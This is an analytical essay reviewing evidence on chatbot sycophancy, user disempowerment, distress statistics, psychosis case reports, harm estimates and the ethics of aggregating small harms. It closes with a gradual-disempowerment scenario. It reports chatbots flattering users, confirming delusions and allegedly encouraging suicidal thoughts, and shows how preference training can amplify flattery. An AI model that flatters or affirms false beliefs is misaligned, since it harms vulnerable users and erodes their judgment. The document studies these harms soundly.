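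The first test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. A language model sorted the answers by whether they explicitly affirmed what the person asking had done or planned, explicitly declined to affirm it, or did neither. Among the explicit answers, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers voted that they had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The third test used 6,560 statements about deception, self-harm, law-breaking and other potentially harmful conduct, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

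Newspapers report that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do. That number appears to be the average of those three figures, so it is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

That calculation left out most answers to the advice requests because they were neither clearly for nor clearly against the user. According to an appendix to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), such answers made up 57% to 86% of the total for each model and 68% for people. As a share of all answers, explicit affirmation comes to about 25% for the models and 12% for people, and two of the 11 models no longer exceed the human rate. The tendency remains but is weaker than the headline figure suggests. It also varies widely by model, from 22% for a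 Qwen model to 71% for one from DeepSeek on the harmful statements, so developers evidently have some control over it.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it.

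After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale for being in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were about one and a half to three times as large in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

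The design makes the effect look larger than ordinary flattery would produce, because it compares an approving chatbot with a critical one. There was no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately picked ambiguous conflicts, so the results don't show that participants who felt more in the right were mistaken. The experiments recorded only intentions, a few minutes later, so it is unknown whether anyone actually apologised.

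Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives and took no side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people no more inclined to blame the other party, and no less able to see that person's point of view, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the two results can both be right, but this one is a reason to doubt that a single flattering chat has much effect.

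Repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their real social contact. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends, since the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

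### Why it matters that people prefer flattery

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. They often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles unlabeled, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

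Since developers train chatbots on human choices, a mild preference can grow into a strong habit. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this gives the flattering answer a lead of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Developers then train the chatbot to maximise r − β · D, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the usual measure of distance, the best solution multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the odds become about 7.4 to 1. The trained chatbot then flatters 88% of the time, even though the raters were nearly indifferent between the two answers.

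The arithmetic assumes that nothing else in training counteracts the effect, but developers can add signals that do. A company that makes its chatbot franker may lose users to one that doesn't. Still, 45% of the people in that comparison did not choose the flattering chatbot, and those who picked the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

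Experiments on quarrels leave out the rarer and more serious cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

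A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. When a user worried about a rare disease because of vague symptoms, the grade was "none" if Claude explained that many conditions share those symptoms and recommended a doctor, and "severe" if it confirmed the self-diagnosis without caveats. Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

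The rates below come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Signs of actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
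| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because it also includes moderate cases. At least 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest rate of any topic, compared with under 1% for software development. In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude typically agreed with a false theory the user already held, such as being the target of organised surveillance, and seldom invented one itself. The user then built on each confirmation.

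Actual harm could be lower than these rates, because a person who asks Claude to word every awkward message may be glad of the help, and someone who already believed in the surveillance may have gone on believing in it anyway. It could also be higher, because most people who regret a decision don't go back and tell the chatbot. The classifier's errors affect the rates too. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If it graded one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

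The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or actions got higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward the kind of distortion that users are least able to notice.

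It is less clear whether training does this. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers did not make the selected ones much more or less disempowering. In this test, at least, the reward model did not reproduce the users' bias, but it did not counteract it either.

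Moderate and severe potential became more common in the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or people growing more willing to confide in a chatbot. Anthropic says sycophancy declined across its model generations, which makes the models a less obvious cause. These findings cover only one company's product, and users of ChatGPT or companion apps may behave quite differently.

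### Trials on loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type to the chatbot, speak to it with its voice set to neutral, or speak to it with its voice set to expressive, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

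On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the season or the holidays could have had the same effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier," but the study cannot confirm this because participants decided how long to use it. Although the analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and use the chatbot more.

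The randomized comparisons are harder to interpret. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. Voice users also talked for longer, so this adjustment removes part of the effect of voice and can create differences that voice didn't cause. Another version of the paper, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of either mode or topic.

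Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, with a browser extension blocking the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. That group also met more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably improve, and they worked about as many hours as the one-day group.

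Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so giving it up did not mean losing companionship. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If that explains the result, the loneliness is a side effect of the chatbot's convenience, and making the chatbot less flattering would not reduce it. The trial has weaknesses, though. Participants knew which group they were in. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

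Studies of companion apps, which people use for company, have had mixed results. Experiments summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer helped more than texting with a chatbot. A six-week study found that a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games, and found no significant difference in social health between the two groups.

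Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, has had better results. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Heinz and colleagues gave it for four weeks to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The users' symptoms improved considerably more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial shows that chatbots do not inevitably cause harm, but it is weak evidence about general chatbots used without supervision, because staff monitored the conversations and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

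These trials all lasted only weeks. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises the possibility that people who practise social skills less with one another slowly lose them without feeling lonely, which a month of questionnaires would miss.

### Suicides and delusions

Lawsuits have made the most serious allegations public. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death, saying that the boy had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

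Both accounts of the messages could be accurate, because a long conversation can contain some replies that urge the user to seek help and others that make matters worse. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. However, each side in a lawsuit chooses which parts of the record to present, and if they settle, those choices are not tested at trial. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused her son's death.

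Doctors' case reports are more neutral and often more detailed. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs included the reassurance "You're not crazy." She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on medication but relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots heavily. The logs show that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but not whether she would have stayed well without it.

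Larger collections of logs have a similar limit. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues on people who reported harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to them were sycophantic. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, that figure can't establish that sycophancy caused the harm, especially since chatbots flatter healthy users too.

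Danish psychiatrists, including Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and reported in 2026 that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of them, most often worsening delusions. These figures don't give a rate of harm, because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up and seems relevant, which makes the count too low, and some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. The notes also described patients who used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

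The hardest problem is that people in distress seek out chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the estimate does not show what put them in that state. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be more than 100,000 such deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to it shortly before they died. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,000 additional deaths a year, which no review of individual cases could identify.

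The same uncertainty applies to lives saved. Maples and colleagues' 2024 survey covered 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be right, but their reports are the same kind of evidence as a bereaved family's belief that a chatbot was to blame. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare hospital admissions and deaths between similar patients with and without access, or before and after a company changed its model. For now, the evidence that chatbots can sustain a delusion in a vulnerable person is fairly strong, because chat logs record it happening, but chatbots could be either raising or lowering the total number of suicides.

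## How large the harm is

A product that harms very few of its users can still harm a great many people. A rough estimate of the total multiplies four numbers:

harm = users × share exposed × added probability of harm × loss per case

For a chatbot that sometimes confirms delusions, the users are the people who talk to it in a year, and the share exposed is the fraction of them whose delusions it confirms. The added probability is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is an exposed person's chance of having, for example, a psychotic episode that year, and p₀ is the same person's chance of having one without the chatbot. The last number is the average severity of an episode.

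Companies and market researchers count users. Researchers estimate exposure from samples of logs or transcripts, and have to distinguish the share of conversations affected from the share of users affected. Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations have severe disempowerment potential, depending on the kind. At the lower rate, someone who has 200 conversations a year would have about a 2% chance of at least one such conversation, if the risk in each were independent. The real share of users affected is probably lower, because the same people return to the same troubling subjects.

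The added probability is the hardest to measure, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the product. Researchers estimate it with trials and natural experiments that compare similar groups. Health economists measure the loss per case in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. They set the values by asking people to compare health problems. On the Global Burden of Disease project's scale, severe depression removes about two thirds of the value of a year and mild depression about 15%. Six months of severe depression is therefore a loss of roughly a third of a QALY, while the death of a healthy 20-year-old is a loss of more than 50.

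Multiplying averages can greatly underestimate harm if the people most likely to be exposed are also the most vulnerable. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable, and exposure raises their risk of a breakdown by one percentage point but doesn't affect anyone else. If 1% of users are exposed at random, the product causes one breakdown per million users, but if half of the exposed users are vulnerable, it causes 50. Anthropic found that signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, predicted disempowerment potential, so an estimate should treat vulnerable users separately. Harm to people who don't use the product, such as the family of a user who becomes psychotic, also needs a separate estimate.

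Errors in the four numbers also multiply. If each number could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be off by a factor of nine.

### The prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in the 1980s that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each had a very low risk of having a baby with the condition, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of the cases.

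By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that adds a 0.001% risk of harm for each of its 800 million users causes 8,000 cases. A companion app that harms 10% of its 10,000 users is far more dangerous to each of them but causes only 1,000. In public health, Rose called the consequence the "prevention paradox": a measure that helps the population a great deal offers very little to each person who takes part. Making the chatbot completely safe would spare 8,000 people, but any given user would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them and might reasonably find the change annoying.

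The figure of 0.001% is close to an actual estimate. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis", and reported the 4,156 responses in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Assuming each reader had about 150 close contacts, he calculated that the 77 reported cases came to 1 in 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. Of the 60 cases with enough detail to classify, 19 involved people who already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 involved people with major risk factors such as drug use. Sixteen people had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly normal, and only six had become fully psychotic with no known warning signs. Counting only cases like those six, Alexander put the rate at 1 in 100,000.

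Alexander checked his method, which relies on readers' guesses about their friends, by using it to estimate how many people have an identical twin or are called Michael. The results were close to the known rates, but people are more likely to know a friend's name than the cause of a friend's breakdown. Roughly one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, which is 25 times the strict rate. If 4% of these people happened to be talking to a chatbot a lot when they fell ill, coincidence could account for the entire strict rate. The strict rate could also understate the harm, because it leaves out everyone whose existing illness a chatbot made worse.

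Rose's point holds only if the small risk is real, and small risks are very hard to tell from zero. A trial would need about 40 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from the usual 25 cases per 100,000 people to 26.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The most widely quoted numbers on chatbot harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

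OpenAI published only percentages. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, The Daily Aus applied them to ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than 800 million, and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. At ChatGPT's more recent total of 1.2 billion weekly users, the same percentages would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. The percentages may well have changed, since OpenAI expected them to shift as its methods improved and users' behaviour changed.

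These figures count people in distress who talked to ChatGPT. They don't measure attributable harm, which is the harm that would not have happened without ChatGPT. Nearly everyone who calls a crisis line is also in distress, but that isn't evidence that crisis lines cause distress. The figures don't even measure the formula's exposure term, because they include people to whom ChatGPT responded well.

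Some of the people counted may not be in distress. OpenAI acknowledges that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. For example, if 0.05% of users truly showed signs of psychosis, and the system flagged nine in ten of them and three in every 10,000 other users, the reported share would be 0.075%, and two in five of the flagged users would be false alarms.

Surveys of the general population provide a baseline for these numbers. According to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance abuse services, 5.3% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted it. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the shares were 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%. *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm* (Butt, Randall and colleagues) reports that 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in England had suicidal thoughts in the year before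 a 2023/4 survey, and 1.0% attempted suicide. Rates elsewhere may be lower. World Health Organization surveys from 2001 to 2007, cited in *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, found that about 2% of people had suicidal thoughts in a given year, in both richer and poorer countries.

These are yearly rates, while OpenAI's are weekly, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long a crisis lasts. If the 1.8% of American adults who make a suicide plan each year spend about a month planning, around 0.15% of adults are planning suicide at any given time, which matches OpenAI's figure. If the planning typically lasts a week, the expected share is only about 0.03%, and ChatGPT's users look unusually troubled. Not everyone who is planning suicide tells a chatbot, which would lower the expected share. But people may be more open with software than with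 an interviewer, and Butt and colleagues note that participants generally reported more when they could answer on a laptop. The comparison is too uncertain to show whether ChatGPT's users are more likely than other adults to be planning suicide.

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania would also not be surprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. NHS England's *Psychotic disorder* puts the share of adults with a psychotic disorder in the past year at 0.4% in 2023/4, and NatCen's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey 2023/4* puts it at 0.5%. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth of NHS England's, but it includes mania as well, and most people with a psychotic disorder are not in an acute state every week.

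If chatbots were causing a large increase in suicidal crises, it should also appear in national trends. SAMHSA found that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts became less common among Americans aged 12 to 25 between 2021 and 2025, as chatbots spread. This is evidence against a very large effect but little evidence against a small one, since 2021 was a pandemic year and young people might have recovered faster without chatbots.

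### Records from the clinic

Clinicians sometimes record in their notes that a chatbot seemed to have made a patient worse. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. A chatbot appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of them (0.013%). Raters judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

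Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a harmful effect over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show signs of illness in a week, whatever the cause. The Danish search of psychiatric notes found potentially harmful consequences in about 0.07% of patients. That is five times the Nashville rate, partly because the Danish search included harms other than psychosis. Both studies miss patients whose doctors never asked.

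Of the 28 interactions, 24 entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's sycophancy, but say their design can't establish causation. More than half the study period came after the release, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during the study period, so most of the cases would have fallen after the release anyway.

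A single case can also have several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a drug-induced episode. If he would have recovered quickly without the chatbot, the extra weeks of illness are attributable to it. They are also attributable to the drugs, since he would have had no episode without them. The harms attributable to each cause can therefore add up to more than the total harm, and a ministry that added separate estimates for drugs and chatbots would count those weeks twice.

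### What a controlled comparison would need

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. A study could test whether they do by comparing hospital and death records for two groups that were alike at the start, only one of which used the chatbot or a particular version of it. Chat logs can't replace those records, because someone who stops writing may have recovered or died.

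Such a study would have to be huge. If 0.9% of people attempt suicide in a year, a trial needs about 180,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase. Detecting a 1% increase takes about 17 million. Few researchers could recruit that many, but a chatbot company could release an update to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. With consent and privacy safeguards, independent researchers could then link users in both halves to their medical records. This would measure the difference between the two versions, not the full effect of having a chatbot, but that difference is what a company most needs to know when deciding which version to release.

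The records would also have to include the cases in which the chatbot helped, because a small difference in how much it helps can determine whether it prevents more suicide attempts than it causes. Suppose that 2% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning would attempt suicide in the following month if they had no chatbot. If bad replies raise the risk to 2.2% for a tenth of them, the chatbot causes 240 attempts. If good replies lower the risk to 1.9% for everyone else, the chatbot prevents 1,080, so there are 840 fewer attempts overall. But if good replies lower the risk only to 1.99%, a difference of 0.09 percentage points, they prevent 108 attempts, and there are 132 more overall.

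### Vendrov and Nixon's million QALYs

The best-known estimate of the total harm from feeds is a back-of-the-envelope calculation in a 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon. They reported that people spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook, more than a billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix, which they rounded to a total of 2.4 billion. Dividing by 24 gives 100 million people using a feed at any moment, or 100 million user-years every year. They assumed that time on existing feeds is 1% worse than time on feeds that served users' values, which comes to one million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) lost each year.

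The first step is accurate to within a factor of two. The three figures add up to 2.14 billion hours, or 89 million user-years, and Vendrov and Nixon acknowledge that recommender systems account for only part of this time. YouTube said in 2018 that its recommendations drove over 70% of viewing. On the other hand, people use feeds only while awake. If a day's wellbeing depends on its 16 waking hours, each of those hours counts for 1.5 times as much as the calculation assumes, and the total rises to 150 million.

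The estimate of a million QALYs depends almost entirely on the 1% figure, which Vendrov and Nixon call conservative but do not support with a measurement. The figure is the gap between existing feeds and better ones that nobody has built. A feed can fall 1% short of that ideal and still make its users happier than they would be without it, so the million QALYs are mostly a missed benefit rather than attributable harm.

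The deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues allows a rough check. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, has a standard deviation of around two, so if it responds in the same way, it rises by about 0.12 points. Under British Treasury guidance, a year in full health is worth about seven points of life satisfaction for a year. On that basis, a user loses 0.12 / 7 ≈ 0.017 QALYs for each year on Facebook. The loss is 1.7 million QALYs for 100 million users like those in the trial, and about 50 million for all three billion people on Facebook.

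That last figure may not apply more widely, because the participants were regular American users who had agreed to leave the platform during an election campaign. The trial also measured the effect of the whole platform, not just its recommender system. The recommender system's share could be zero, since experiments by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, which changed only the feed, found no effect on wellbeing.

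Vendrov and Nixon thought the true figure could easily be "two orders of magnitude more or less", or anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. Vendrov wrote of the essay's scores for the problem that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The top of the range is hard to reach through time on the feed alone. If 100 million user-years led to a loss of 100 million QALYs, every hour on a feed would be worth no more to people than an hour of unconsciousness. A loss that large requires harm that continues after people put the phone down, through their sleep, friendships or politics.

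A range this wide also makes the average much higher than the median. If the two ends mark a 95% range on a bell curve of orders of magnitude, the median is still a million, but the average is about 16 million, because the few very bad possibilities add more to it than all the others combined. Someone who ranks problems by expected harm would use the larger figure, which depends mostly on the part of the range with the least evidence.

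A similar calculation for chatbots shows how much mild effects matter. At Alexander's strict rate, 1.2 billion users would have 12,000 psychotic episodes a year. If each episode causes a loss of 0.4 QALYs, about the same as half a year of acute psychosis, the total loss would be 4,800 QALYs a year. But if chatbots made the same users 0.1% worse off, the loss would be 1.2 million QALYs a year. Case reports and lawsuits can't reveal an effect that mild, no matter how many accumulate.

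### Subtracting the benefits

The same is true of mild benefits. If a chatbot saves people some tedious work and makes a billion of them 0.1% better off, the gain is a million QALYs, enough to cancel out the harm Vendrov and Nixon estimate. By the conversion above, 0.1% is 0.0035 standard deviations of life satisfaction, and a trial would need about 1.3 million people in each group to detect it. Nobody has run a trial that large, which is the main reason it is unclear even whether the total is a harm or a benefit.

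Companies' figures on benefits mostly describe how people use AI. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) states that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This figure doesn't show that they learn more than they would have from a textbook or a teacher, and it might include pupils who have ChatGPT write their essays.

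Economists often measure the benefit of a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American Facebook user wanted about $48 to leave the site for a month. The total benefit looks enormous when that figure is multiplied by hundreds of millions of users.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a flaw in this method. In a 2023 study, American college students who used TikTok wanted an average of $59 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Yet they would have paid $28 for all the students at their college, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The students valued their accounts because being the only one without an account is unpleasant, and many would have preferred that the apps did not exist. The usual method would count the $59 as a benefit,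 though much of it is compensation for being left out, a harm the app itself creates. Older people who use Facebook to follow their grandchildren may feel quite differently.

Calculating net harm also involves an implicit moral assumption that enough small benefits can make up for severe harms, for example that a billion small conveniences could outweigh a few hundred suicides. Philosophers have argued about this assumption for decades.

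### Whether small harms add up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued for taking tiny harms seriously by imagining a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts very wrongly, even though no victim would notice if one of them stopped. Similarly, if several hundred notifications and autoplay settings each take a few seconds of sleep from a teenager, the teenager ends up exhausted even though no single engineer has done noticeable damage.

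In Parfit's story the small harms all fall on the same people, which makes it easier to accept that they add up. Alastair Norcross defends the more controversial claim that small harms to many people can outweigh a great harm to one. *Comparing Harms* (1997) uses the example of motorway speed limits. A lower limit would save some lives but make millions of journeys slightly longer. Most people think a government may leave the limit where it is, and Norcross argues that by thinking this they accept that enough inconvenience can outweigh a death.

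T. M. Scanlon's example supports the opposite conclusion. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do so at once, however many millions are watching. He judges a decision by whether each person could reasonably object to it, so the viewers' complaints can't be added together, and no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

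Frances Kamm argues that some benefits shouldn't count at all when lives are at stake. In her example, a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be wrong to let the sore throat break the tie, because the first stranger would lose an equal chance of living over something trivial.

Few people want to rule out all adding up of harms to different people, since that would seem to make saving one life as good as saving a million. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a middle position, in which claims add up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is serious enough if a person could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. You may save your own legs instead of a stranger's life, so enough people facing paralysis can together outweigh one person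 facing death, but no number of headaches can, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Critics object that wherever the line falls, two almost equally bad harms on either side of it would get completely different treatment.

How serious a loss of a million QALYs is depends on who is right in this dispute. If two billion people share the loss equally, each loses the equivalent of about four and a half hours of good life a year. For Norcross, the total is as bad as the deaths of 20,000 people with 50 good years ahead of them. For Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve, each person's mild dissatisfaction is at most as bad as a headache, and no number of such losses could justify letting even one person die. But if the same million QALYs were lost by three million teenagers who each spent six months severely depressed, all five philosophers would consider the harm very serious.

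Risk makes the disagreement harder to settle. A defender of Scanlon can reply to Norcross that every driver gains time in exchange for a tiny risk, so no particular person is sacrificed. A chatbot company could say the same about an added risk of 1 in 100,000, provided that its users know about the risk and each of them benefits on balance, given that risk. This argument is weaker for children, for people with a history of psychosis, whose risk is much higher, and for relatives, who gain nothing. And if the company is practically certain that thousands of people will be harmed, it seems strange for its duty to them to depend on whether it knows who they are.

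An estimate is more useful if it reports severe cases and mild losses separately, because there is no agreement on whether the two should be added together. Readers can then combine them if they accept aggregation, or look at the severe cases alone if they don't.

### Whether the worst case has a limit

All of these estimates assume that society stays roughly as it is and that products make some people worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. It argues that ordinary, incremental use of AI could permanently take away humanity's influence over its own future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Anthropic uses "disempowerment" for a different idea, which concerns individual users and their conversations.

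The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can go on strike or refuse orders. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to use them, and those that refuse fall behind. People can still vote and buy things, but they lose the leverage they had because they were needed. The three spheres also affect one another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made culture can persuade people that the change is good. In the worst case, humans can no longer get food, land or energy, and die out.

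Oil states are a partial precedent, because governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and many of them are less accountable. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil was found. This suggests that a loss of leverage is dangerous, but not that it always leads to a loss of control.

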